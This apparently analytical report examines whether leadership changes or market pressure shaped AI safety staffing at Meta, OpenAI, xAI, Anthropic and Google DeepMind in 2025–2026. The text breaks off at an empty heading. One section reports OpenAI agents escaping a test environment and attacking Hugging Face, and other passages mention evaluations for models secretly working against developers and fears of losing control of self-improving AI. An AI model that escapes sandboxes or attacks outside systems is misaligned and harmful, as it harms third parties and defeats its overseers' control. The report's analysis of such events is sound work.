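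### The autumn job cuts and LeCun's exit

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new division, leaving just under 3,000 people, according to CNBC. The cuts affected FAIR (Meta's long-standing research lab), AI product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, the small group that included most of the expensive recruits. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

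His April memo gave that advice, so a leader's beliefs about how many people a good research team needs probably did shape the cuts. Whether safety's share rose or fell depends on how many of the 600 worked on safety. If Meta dismissed safety researchers at the same rate as everyone else, about one in six, the share stayed the same.

The same week, the New York Times reported that Meta was laying off more than 100 people who checked products for privacy and other risks and was automating much of their work. Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Meta evidently had to continue the reviews but not keep the reviewers, which weakens the idea that ethics and compliance teams are safe from cuts when the law requires their work.

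Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, announced on 19 November that he was leaving to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He believed large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta had just invested heavily in them. He had reported to Wang since the summer. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, and that Wang had no research experience.

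LeCun's exit probably changed the beliefs at the top of Meta's AI work less than it appears to, because he had stopped running FAIR day to day in 2018 and had not run the Llama models. He could argue for resources but not assign them. In the work that mattered most to Zuckerberg, Wang took over from Al-Dahle, whose views on catastrophic risk are barely on record.

Wang doesn't control all of Meta's AI staff either. According to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, in March 2026 the company created an applied AI engineering organisation that reports to Bosworth and has up to 50 employees per manager.

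### The Virtue AI team

The clearest change in Meta's safety staff came a year after Wang arrived. In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the start-up Virtue AI, and other members of its team. Virtue sold tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, blocking harmful behaviour while a system runs, and governance. An internal memo quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) called safe and reliable systems "foundational" for a company that ships AI products to billions of people. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Wang's division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR.

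On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting the Virtue AI team go. Gold wrote that the arrangement had lasted four months, though the published dates are just over three months apart. Stone said it "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He said the division remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

The Korean broadcaster SBS News' *AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고* suggests a less innocent explanation, noting that Song had recently co-written a paper warning that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could end in human extinction, while Zuckerberg was opposing calls for a slowdown. A clash of beliefs is possible, but Song was a prominent Berkeley professor whose interest in AI safety was public long before June, so Meta almost certainly knew about it when it hired her. Virtue's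 products also dealt mainly with the security of systems already in use, which Meta needs whatever its managers think about extinction.

The timing also allows a commercial explanation. Meta launched the Muse assistant on 8 September, and a company may want outside security experts more in the months before a launch than in the month after. The dates are the only evidence for this.

Whatever the reason for the reversal, a change of leader can't explain it, because Zuckerberg and Wang were in charge both when Meta hired the team and when it dismissed them. An annual headcount would also miss the episode, because counts in May and November would both leave out the Virtue staff. Outsiders can't tell what Meta spent on the team, because it hired the people without buying their company and did not disclose the terms.

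### What LeCun, Zuckerberg and Wang have said

LeCun was the most dismissive of the three. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that warnings of an existential threat from AI were "complete B.S." He did think safety needed work, and he expected engineers to design limits into AI systems, just as they had gradually made jet engines reliable.

Zuckerberg's views on AI risk have changed more in emphasis than in substance. In 2017, he called doomsday warnings irresponsible. In July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he complained of a discourse "filled with doom" and said Meta would resume releasing some open models. He argued that the best protection is to give everyone a powerful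 AI agent so that people's competing interests keep one another in check. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said the concentration of power worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg also rejected the idea of aligning a single superintelligence with everyone's values and defined alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. Under this definition, training an agent to do what its user asks counts as alignment work, and it also makes a better product. Meta could therefore report a large rise in alignment research without adding anyone who studies how to control a system that is trying to escape control.

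Wang has sounded more alarmed. On 22 November 2026, days after a mathematician at Anthropic said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's AI model Claude, Wang published an essay saying that superintelligence was arriving. In passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He wrote that avoiding a "handover" of society to AI would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. The Free Press Journal points out that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

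Wang and Zuckerberg disagree on paper about AI that sets its own goals, which Zuckerberg wrote in August is "not inherently harmful by itself" so long as people keep most of the power. But they have made the same practical recommendation. Zuckerberg wanted labs to spend enough computing power on self-improving AI to stay competitive and the large majority on serving people, and Wang repeated the call in November.

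This advice also suits Meta, which has billions of users to serve and did not release a model it calls frontier-class until October 2026. A rule against racing towards self-improvement would constrain the labs ahead of Meta more than Meta itself. Wang may well believe everything in his essay, but publishing it did him no harm at work.

### Whether a change of beliefs can be dated

Wang had voiced his worries before the essay appeared. In September, Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reported him calling a race towards self-improvement one of the riskiest routes to losing control. Better evidence is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in March 2025, before he joined Meta, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The paper is mostly about rivalry between states, but it treats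 a runaway cycle of AI improving AI as a threat, partly because it could lead to loss of control. Some of the paper's opinions may be more his co-authors' than his.

He has also dated his own change of mind to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a school mathematics competition. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as describing it as a moment of "everything is about to change". He was recalling this two years later, and he was talking about the speed of progress rather than its dangers, but his account fits the 2025 paper.

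If Wang already held his beliefs when he arrived, they entered Meta's management in June 2025. The usual account would then predict more safety work at Meta afterwards, since the new head worried more than the chief scientist did. The record since then is mixed. The division shrank in October 2025, gained the Virtue team in June 2026 and lost it by October, seven weeks before Wang's essay. Between the team's hiring and dismissal, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Meta announced this gain in decision rights in the same essay that contained the complaint about doom.

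The value of those rights depends on whether the directors can refuse Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes that elect them. As an example of restraint, both men say that Meta held Muse back for months to work on safety and security, although Zuckerberg's essay warned that even a month's enforced delay could endanger America's lead. Safety may have been the main reason, but Meta also had other reasons to wait, since its finance chief keeps saying that the model has to be good.

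Wang wrote in a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that Meta was "investing more in safety every day", but he gave no figures. Meta's infrastructure spending is set to almost double in 2026, so the company could spend 50% more on safety and still see safety's share of spending fall.

### Safe Superintelligence

Meta's hiring also led to a change of chief executive at another lab, Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, and Gross was its chief executive. Investors valued it at $32 billion in the spring of 2025, and Meta tried to buy it, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta at the end of June, and on 3 July Sutskever announced that he had taken over as chief executive. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross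 was the only person from the company who joined Meta.

The commercial shock directly caused the departure, through an offer to one man. Poor results did not contribute, because Safe Superintelligence had no products or revenue. Most of the confounding that affects Meta's case is absent here, since falling sales did not push the directors towards both a new leader and a new budget.

The case can't show much about the effect of a new leader's beliefs. Sutskever had set the company's purpose before he succeeded Gross, so his views had already shaped its plans. It is also unclear what a smaller safety share would look like at a company whose only project is meant to be safe superintelligence. Reuters reported that the company had ten employees in September 2024. In a group that small, one safety researcher's resignation would change the share more than most changes of leader would.

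### Meta against the four tests

Meta's 2025 leadership change fails the first test. Al-Dahle lost the job of leading the main model work because Llama 4 disappointed Zuckerberg, and Wang got it because he had a plan for doing better.

Whether the leadership's beliefs changed depends on whom Wang replaced. His beliefs differed sharply from those of LeCun, who didn't control the resources, and may or may not have differed from those of Al-Dahle, who did. Zuckerberg, who was above them all, kept his position. If his opinions hardly changed, they can't account for a difference between 2024 and 2026, but they might still explain why a more worried deputy like Wang made less difference than his essays would suggest.

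The shock caused the appointment and continued through every later change in staff, from the October cuts to the Virtue dismissal. Moving the window of comparison therefore doesn't help separate the effects of the shock from those of the new leader, though it would at a company where the leader happened to change a few months before or after a bad year.

The fourth test needs counts of safety staff and computing power from before April 2025 and from after the new division had settled, using the same definition of safety for both. That definition must separate work on controlling AI from work on making agents obey their users, which Zuckerberg now also calls alignment. Staff should be measured by headcount rather than payroll, and Virtue staff should be included only for the months they worked there. Meta's personnel records would probably supply the headcount, since the company knows who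 was on each team before Llama 4 came out.

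## OpenAI's reorganisations before a share sale in 2026

OpenAI rebuilt its leadership in 2026 while its revenue was growing fast and it was preparing to list its shares, whereas Meta had rebuilt its AI leadership in 2025 because a model had disappointed. Over the year, OpenAI closed one team, moved its safety researchers under an executive who also leads research, and dismissed three of those researchers. It also lost its second most senior executive because of illness.

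### The order of events

| Date | Leaders and safety staff | Business and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Altman sends staff a "code red" memo |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team | |
| March | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | OpenAI winds down its Sora video app |
| April | Fidji Simo goes on medical leave | |
| June | | OpenAI files confidentially for a share sale |
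| 6 to 10 July | Simo, Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke announce their exits; safety teams move under Mia Glaese | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| 11 to 13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| End of July | Senior staff in several teams take over Preparedness work | |
| August | The head of ethics leaves | Two senior business executives leave |
| September | Altman promises outside evaluators the access of an employee | |
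| Autumn | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | |
| November | Four outside organisations agree to assess OpenAI's models | OpenAI breaks up its robotics team; California sues |

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to the Superalignment team. If it was, OpenAI closed two such teams in under two years, both while Altman was chief executive. Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

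The Information reported that, in the March change, Altman stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams so that he could concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. The change did not arise from a dispute. Altman presumably held the same views on AI risk in April as in February, but his commercial work left him less time to act on them.

### Preparing to sell shares

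OpenAI's confidential filing came a week after Anthropic's, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles*. The July article added that OpenAI was reportedly putting off the listing until at least the following year. By November, the company was preparing for a possible listing in early 2027 and seeking another round of private funding, according to a Fortune report cited in Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Bloomberg had reported in September that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. According to the Russian trade site Sostav, revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, but the company was still making large operating losses.

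This shock differed from the advertising slump of 2022 because investors were offering OpenAI more money than before, and the pressure came from having to look like a company worth buying. It is uncertain whether that pressure reduces or increases safety resources. Managers may drop safety work because it earns nothing. But they may also expand it, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks, and a scandal just before the listing could lower the price.

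The departures on the business side look like preparation for the sale. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after less than a year, in the same week as Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said Greg Brockman, the company's president, was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another source said the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The article also lists the heads of safety and ethics among those who left, and it isn't clear whether the source meant them too.

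### Teams that had nothing to do with safety

In his "code red" memo, Altman made improving ChatGPT the priority. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI then wound down several projects that did not involve language models, and that the teams behind its image and video generators had limited resources. In March Simo told staff not to be "distracted by side quests". The same month Altman announced the end of the Sora video app, which employees had complained was using up computing power, and Disney dropped a planned $1 billion investment as a result. In November the company broke up its robotics team, moving the researchers to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the hardware and applications engineers to Brockman.

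These closures allow a comparison that the 2024 case did not. On the public record, the safety teams fared about the same as other research that did little for the main products, or a little better. Chen's organisation absorbed both the robotics researchers and the safety teams, but the safety teams kept a head of their own. If OpenAI's leaders had reorganised safety because they no longer took AI risk seriously, the safety teams should have fared worse than the other research.

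OpenAI treated safety work about as well as robotics, which is evidence against hostility to safety work in particular. This comparison is much weaker evidence against indifference, because someone had to decide which projects counted as side quests. A leader who expected catastrophe would have protected safety work alongside the flagship models. Treating it like robotics fits a leader who thinks of safety as one useful project among several.

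Closing Sora freed computing power, but no one outside OpenAI knows where it went. If the safety teams received some of it, 2026 could have been a good year for them in terms of computing power.

### Simo's illness

Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's products and business operations under Altman, first as chief executive of applications and later as chief executive of AGI deployment. In early April 2026 she told staff that she was taking several weeks of leave because of a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic disorder of the nervous system. She had been open about the diagnosis since before she joined the company (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). On 9 July she announced that she was giving up the job (Ray, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*, 2026), and she became a part-time adviser.

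Of the leaders' exits from frontier labs described so far, Simo's is the closest to exogenous, because her illness dates from 2019 and has nothing to do with OpenAI's sales. The timing is a little less clearly exogenous because, like most people with long illnesses, she had some choice about when to leave. She wrote in April that she had postponed tests and treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day's work, and in July that she was making the decision now because she had failed to make it many times before.

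The larger difficulty is that Simo was not in charge of safety research, so the memo reassigning her duties when she went on leave did not include it. Brockman took over the product teams, while the strategy chief Jason Kwon, the finance chief Sarah Friar and Dresser divided business and operations. Altman had overseen the safety teams until March, and Chen announced their new structure in July.

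Simo's influence on safety was indirect. Product teams compete with researchers for chips, and whoever runs them has a say in when a model is ready to sell, so a change of leader could affect safety. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites CNBC's report that OpenAI did not plan to replace her and that Brockman was now second-in-command. Brockman had defended OpenAI's approach to safety alongside Altman in 2024, so his views are partly on record. Simo made her career in consumer products at Facebook and Instacart and had no similar record on catastrophic risk.

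Chen's reorganisation of the safety teams became public on 10 July, the day after Simo's announcement. The close dates are weak evidence of a connection, because Simo had already been away for three months. Any measure of the effect of her absence should start in April, when Brockman took over the products, which leaves only about two months before the filing for a share sale.

Another executive, chief marketing officer Kate Rouch, stepped down that April to recover from cancer. Both women left for health reasons, and neither decided how much OpenAI spent on safety.

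### Safety under a research executive

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had led its safety systems group since 2024. His work covered alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. In July Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, wrote that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, so his departure can't have caused it but may have resulted from it.

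Chen explained in the memo that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He did not cite anyone's opinion of AI risk. Taken at face value, he was admitting that the pace of the race had reshaped the safety organisation. Managers sometimes present a preference as a necessity, but Chen had little to gain by inventing this explanation, since OpenAI itself chose the faster schedule.

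Critics thought the reorganisation made OpenAI's safety teams less independent. The blogger aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the reporting line mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. Glaese reports to Chen, who is responsible for producing the models that her safety teams must judge. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

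Chen defended the move by saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". After the similar move in 2024, several outside AI safety experts had given some support to the general idea, telling Holmes that separating the Superalignment team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because this can set the separated groups against each other.

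Both readings are reasonable, as they were when Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Safety staff inside the research group can see a model months before release, when its training is still easy to change, but they have nobody independent to argue for them. A list of launches that safety staff delayed or altered before and after July would help decide between the readings, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

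Glaese had led alignment, so her appointment also doesn't fit the pattern of a careless leader replacing a careful one. Her promotion put a research executive in charge of safety and also gave a safety specialist a senior post in research.

The faster schedule leaves less staff time to test each model, even if safety's headcount and share of the staff stay the same. If 40 people test four major models a year, each model gets ten person-years of testing. If the company starts releasing eight a year with the same 40 testers, each gets five. Better tools could make up some of the difference.

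### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its catastrophic-risk team, at the end of July, and that the company described the change as streamlining before its share sale. The Next Web repeated the report, then added a long correction because OpenAI denied it.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree less than the headlines suggested. According to Constantin, the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. These accounts could describe the same arrangement. Constantin notes that the division of responsibilities isn't in dispute, that the newspaper has not withdrawn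 its report, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

It is unclear whether a single team still looks at all the risks together. It would be a loss if no one did, because a model's skills can be dangerous in combination. Jain, whom OpenAI now calls its head of safety rather than its interim head, may do this, but she also has other duties. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still employed a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year. The spokesperson's statement in August did not mention that post.

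Safety staff and probably money stayed the same in this case, while decision rights may have changed. A researcher counting safety resources would record a large cut if they coded it as "team closed", but no cut if they relied on OpenAI's statement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI worked out only a week later that its own systems were probably responsible. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that some safety experts thought the models might have reached a risk category that would trigger restrictions under OpenAI's own policy.

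The attack is a new kind of confounder because it increases safety resources. After a public failure of this size, almost any management would spend more on safety, whether out of alarm or to reassure customers, regulators and future shareholders. If Glaese's teams have grown by the end of 2026, her appointment will look like a success, though they might have grown as much under Heidecke.

Chen's memo came before the attack, so the attack did not cause the merger of safety and research. The reported changes to Preparedness came two weeks after the attack, but they were not what one would expect from a frightened company, unless OpenAI thought that specialists inside each team would catch problems sooner.

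The investigation is another complication because it took up the time of several safety researchers, one of whom was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their salaries count as safety spending in July, as they did in June, but their planned research presumably had to wait.

OpenAI's leaders may also be partly responsible for the attack. In November, California sued the company. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If these allegations are true, the leaders' earlier choices helped to cause the incidents, and a study that adjusted for the incidents would remove part of the effect it was trying to find. The debt that Musk loaded onto Twitter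 raised the same problem.

### Three dismissals

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the matter involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI said the misconduct went further and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The three believe OpenAI used the breach as a pretext and dismissed them for their advocacy.

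*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their work. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and was METR's contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Wang helped to lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had recently criticised the industry's course in public. Wang had also signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, as had 394 OpenAI employees, according to the letter. That is about 9% of the staff, based on The Information's count of roughly 4,500 employees in March.

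Only OpenAI and the three people it dismissed have the facts needed to judge whether the dismissals were fair. The effect on headcount is negligible. The letter's main complaint is that behaviour the company considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, safety staff who kept their jobs lost influence. But the accusation comes from people with a strong personal stake in it, and colleagues who are afraid to speak can't easily confirm it.

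The timing is also consistent with both explanations. A company about to sell shares has a stronger reason than usual to punish leaks, because selective disclosure of confidential information can create legal trouble. It also has a stronger reason to quiet employees who say publicly that its product may kill everyone.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same autumn. He is counted separately from the other three, whom the company removed, because his exit is evidence of his own decision and not the company's.

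### Outside assessors

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

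Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two reports and may explain publicly what limits it worked under. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

This falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, Apollo's terms require them to tell the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied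 that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest, but most of the restrictions it lists are in the assessors' own announcements.

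The agreements are weak, but they add to OpenAI's safety resources. A staff count would not include the assessors, because other organisations employ them. OpenAI made the agreements under the same chief executive and research chief it had had all year. Commentators disagree about why. ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, citing the voluntary accord that the company had signed at the White House in September, while thezvi thought that no one was making it act. The company announced the programme within days of California's lawsuit and after a competitor had made a pledge.

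Altman copied an offer that Anthropic made first, so the pledge is also a spillover, and Anthropic can't serve as the unaffected lab in a comparison.

### The year against the four tests

Three changes in 2026 affected who could direct resources at OpenAI.

| Change | Cause unrelated to the business? | Successor's beliefs known to differ? | No commercial shock nearby? | Safety resources measured? |
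|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman stops overseeing safety, March | No, he wanted time to raise capital | No | No | No |
| Simo leaves, April to July | Mostly | No, and she did not run safety | No | No |
| Glaese takes over safety, July | No, Chen cited faster releases | No, she had led alignment | No | No |

Simo's exit, which followed illness, is the only one that may have had a cause unrelated to the company's situation, but Simo did not lead research or safety. The case would have been much more useful if a head of research or safety had fallen ill in the same month, though the share sale and the Hugging Face attack would still have made it hard to interpret.

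OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in September 2024 and about 4,500 eighteen months later, so its safety staff would have had to grow to about 2.6 times its size to remain the same share of the workforce. OpenAI knows whether that happened, but no rule requires it to report safety headcount separately in its registration statement.

### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026, when SpaceX was planning a share sale of its own. Soon afterwards, former xAI employees told The Verge that safety had become a dead department there. Musk rejected the criticism and said that safety was everybody's job, not the task of a separate department. Both accounts are consistent with xAI having no separate safety team, and outsiders have no figures from which to judge whether its other staff do safety work.

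The merger changed xAI's access to capital, but Musk ran both companies before it and the combined company afterwards. Any change in safety staffing after February was therefore not caused by a new leader's beliefs.

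## Cases where only the leaders or only the market changed

SpaceX's takeover of xAI changed the lab's finances but left Elon Musk in charge. In most of the other cases so far, the leaders and the market changed together, so more detail about them won't show which change affected the safety staff. A lab where only one changed is better evidence, even if less happened there.

### The four combinations

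| | No commercial shock | Commercial shock |
|---|---|---|
| Same leaders | Ordinary years, useful for seeing how safety resources drift anyway | Anthropic in 2026, Google DeepMind from mid-2023 to July 2026, Meta's closure of Responsible Innovation in 2022 |
| New leaders | No clean case. DeepMind in 2019 comes nearest | Twitter in 2022, Meta in 2025, most of OpenAI's changes |

Suppose a lab loses customers in the same quarter that it gets a new head of research, and the share of its staff working on safety then falls by five percentage points. The lost customers could account for all of that fall or none of it. Suppose a similar lab also loses customers but keeps its head of research, and its safety share falls by three points. Commercial pressure then explains about three of the five points at the first lab, and the change of leader explains about two.

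Those two points could still mean that the new leader would have cut safety work in any year, or only when chips were short. To tell which, a researcher needs a lab that changed its leader in a calm year. The subtraction is also valid only if the labs would have reacted to the same shock in the same way, which is a lot to assume about companies as different as Google and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

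Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began in 2021. In October 2024, co-founder Jared Kaplan replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as responsible scaling officer, the person who oversees the company's safety policy. Sixteen months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known promise.

The market had changed far more than Anthropic's management. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) mentioned the rewrite of the pledge alongside $30 billion of new funding and the success of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Later that year, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

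The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes it possible to compare the old promise with the new one.

| | Before | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| When Anthropic would delay | Whenever its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability | When it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that every close rival has contained its own risks |
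| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements attached to each level | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |

The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even if Anthropic were leading, it would stop delaying once it no longer believed that it had "a significant lead". A company rarely has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, so the condition for delaying may never hold.

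Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post that accompanied the new text, gave three further reasons: tests had been too ambiguous to establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. The post cited a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

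According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some now see no value in any lab's safety commitments. In its defense, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and a footnote in earlier versions even allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. But a promise that depends on how competitors behave is much weaker than the one most readers thought Anthropic had made in 2023.

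Neither document gives a number for safety staff or spending. The policy puts the responsible scaling officer in charge of "the allocation of sufficient resources" without defining sufficient. The only published figure is the 6% of research computing that went to safety in one week of July 2026, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. So the rewrite is evidence about how decisions are made, not about resources. A finding that safeguards were inadequate would once have obliged Anthropic to stop, but now it goes into a risk report that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

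Eight days before the policy rewrite, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had just quit Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings. Their departures may have had nothing to do with the new policy, which was not yet public.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence in this industry that a lab can give up a safety constraint without changing its leaders. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure was the reason, because the company had also come closer to having to keep its promise to pause. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, and promising one required no sacrifice. In 2025 the company built the safeguards for its third level, by its own account "at reasonable costs", and it rewrote the policy before reaching the fourth.

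Growth also made a pause more expensive. Using Gan's figures for computing and infrastructure, a delay that left a tenth of Anthropic's capacity idle for three months would have wasted about $140 million in the spring of 2025 and about $560 million a year later. Amodei could have been equally worried about catastrophe in both years and still have been more willing to pause in 2025.

Anthropic did not give in to every demand in this period. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded by naming it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Because the refusal cost Anthropic money, it is good evidence of conviction about how governments use AI, but not about the risk of losing control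 of AI.

### Google DeepMind under Hassabis

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind from the merger of April 2023 until August 2026. Google was behind at the start, when Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. It was ahead in late 2025, when its Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By the summer of 2026 it was behind again. Commercial pressure rose, fell and rose again under one leader, so a regular count of safety staff over those three years would have been useful.

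Only a partial count of Google's safety staff exists. Its team working on severe risks from advanced AI reported growing by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in about twenty months. It then had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was included. Alphabet's total staff shrank by about 4% in 2023. The team's growth is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always takes resources from safety work, though the team was small and decided for itself whom to count. Google has not published a comparable figure since.

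Reorganisations also changed safety's share of DeepMind's staff without any hiring or firing. In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*), which immediately enlarged DeepMind's safety staff. Later that year Google also put the Gemini app team under Hassabis (Google, *The AI opportunity*), and safety's share fell again.

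In 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but DeepMind also published a long plan for the technical safety of artificial general intelligence. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of the safety team's leaders, described their group as the main one at DeepMind working directly on existential risk and said it now focused more on "landing things in production".

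OpenAI's leaders had defended the same shift towards work on current models after they closed the Superalignment team, and Meta had moved its Responsible AI staff in the same direction. Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg have very different public records on AI risk, so a shift at all three companies probably had a common cause. It could have been the race, or the models could have become capable enough for work on current ones to matter more.

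Some safety staff left for reasons unrelated to chips or beliefs about extinction. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 because Google had agreed to let the American military use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks. He had lobbied inside the company for months before resigning.

### Hassabis's successor

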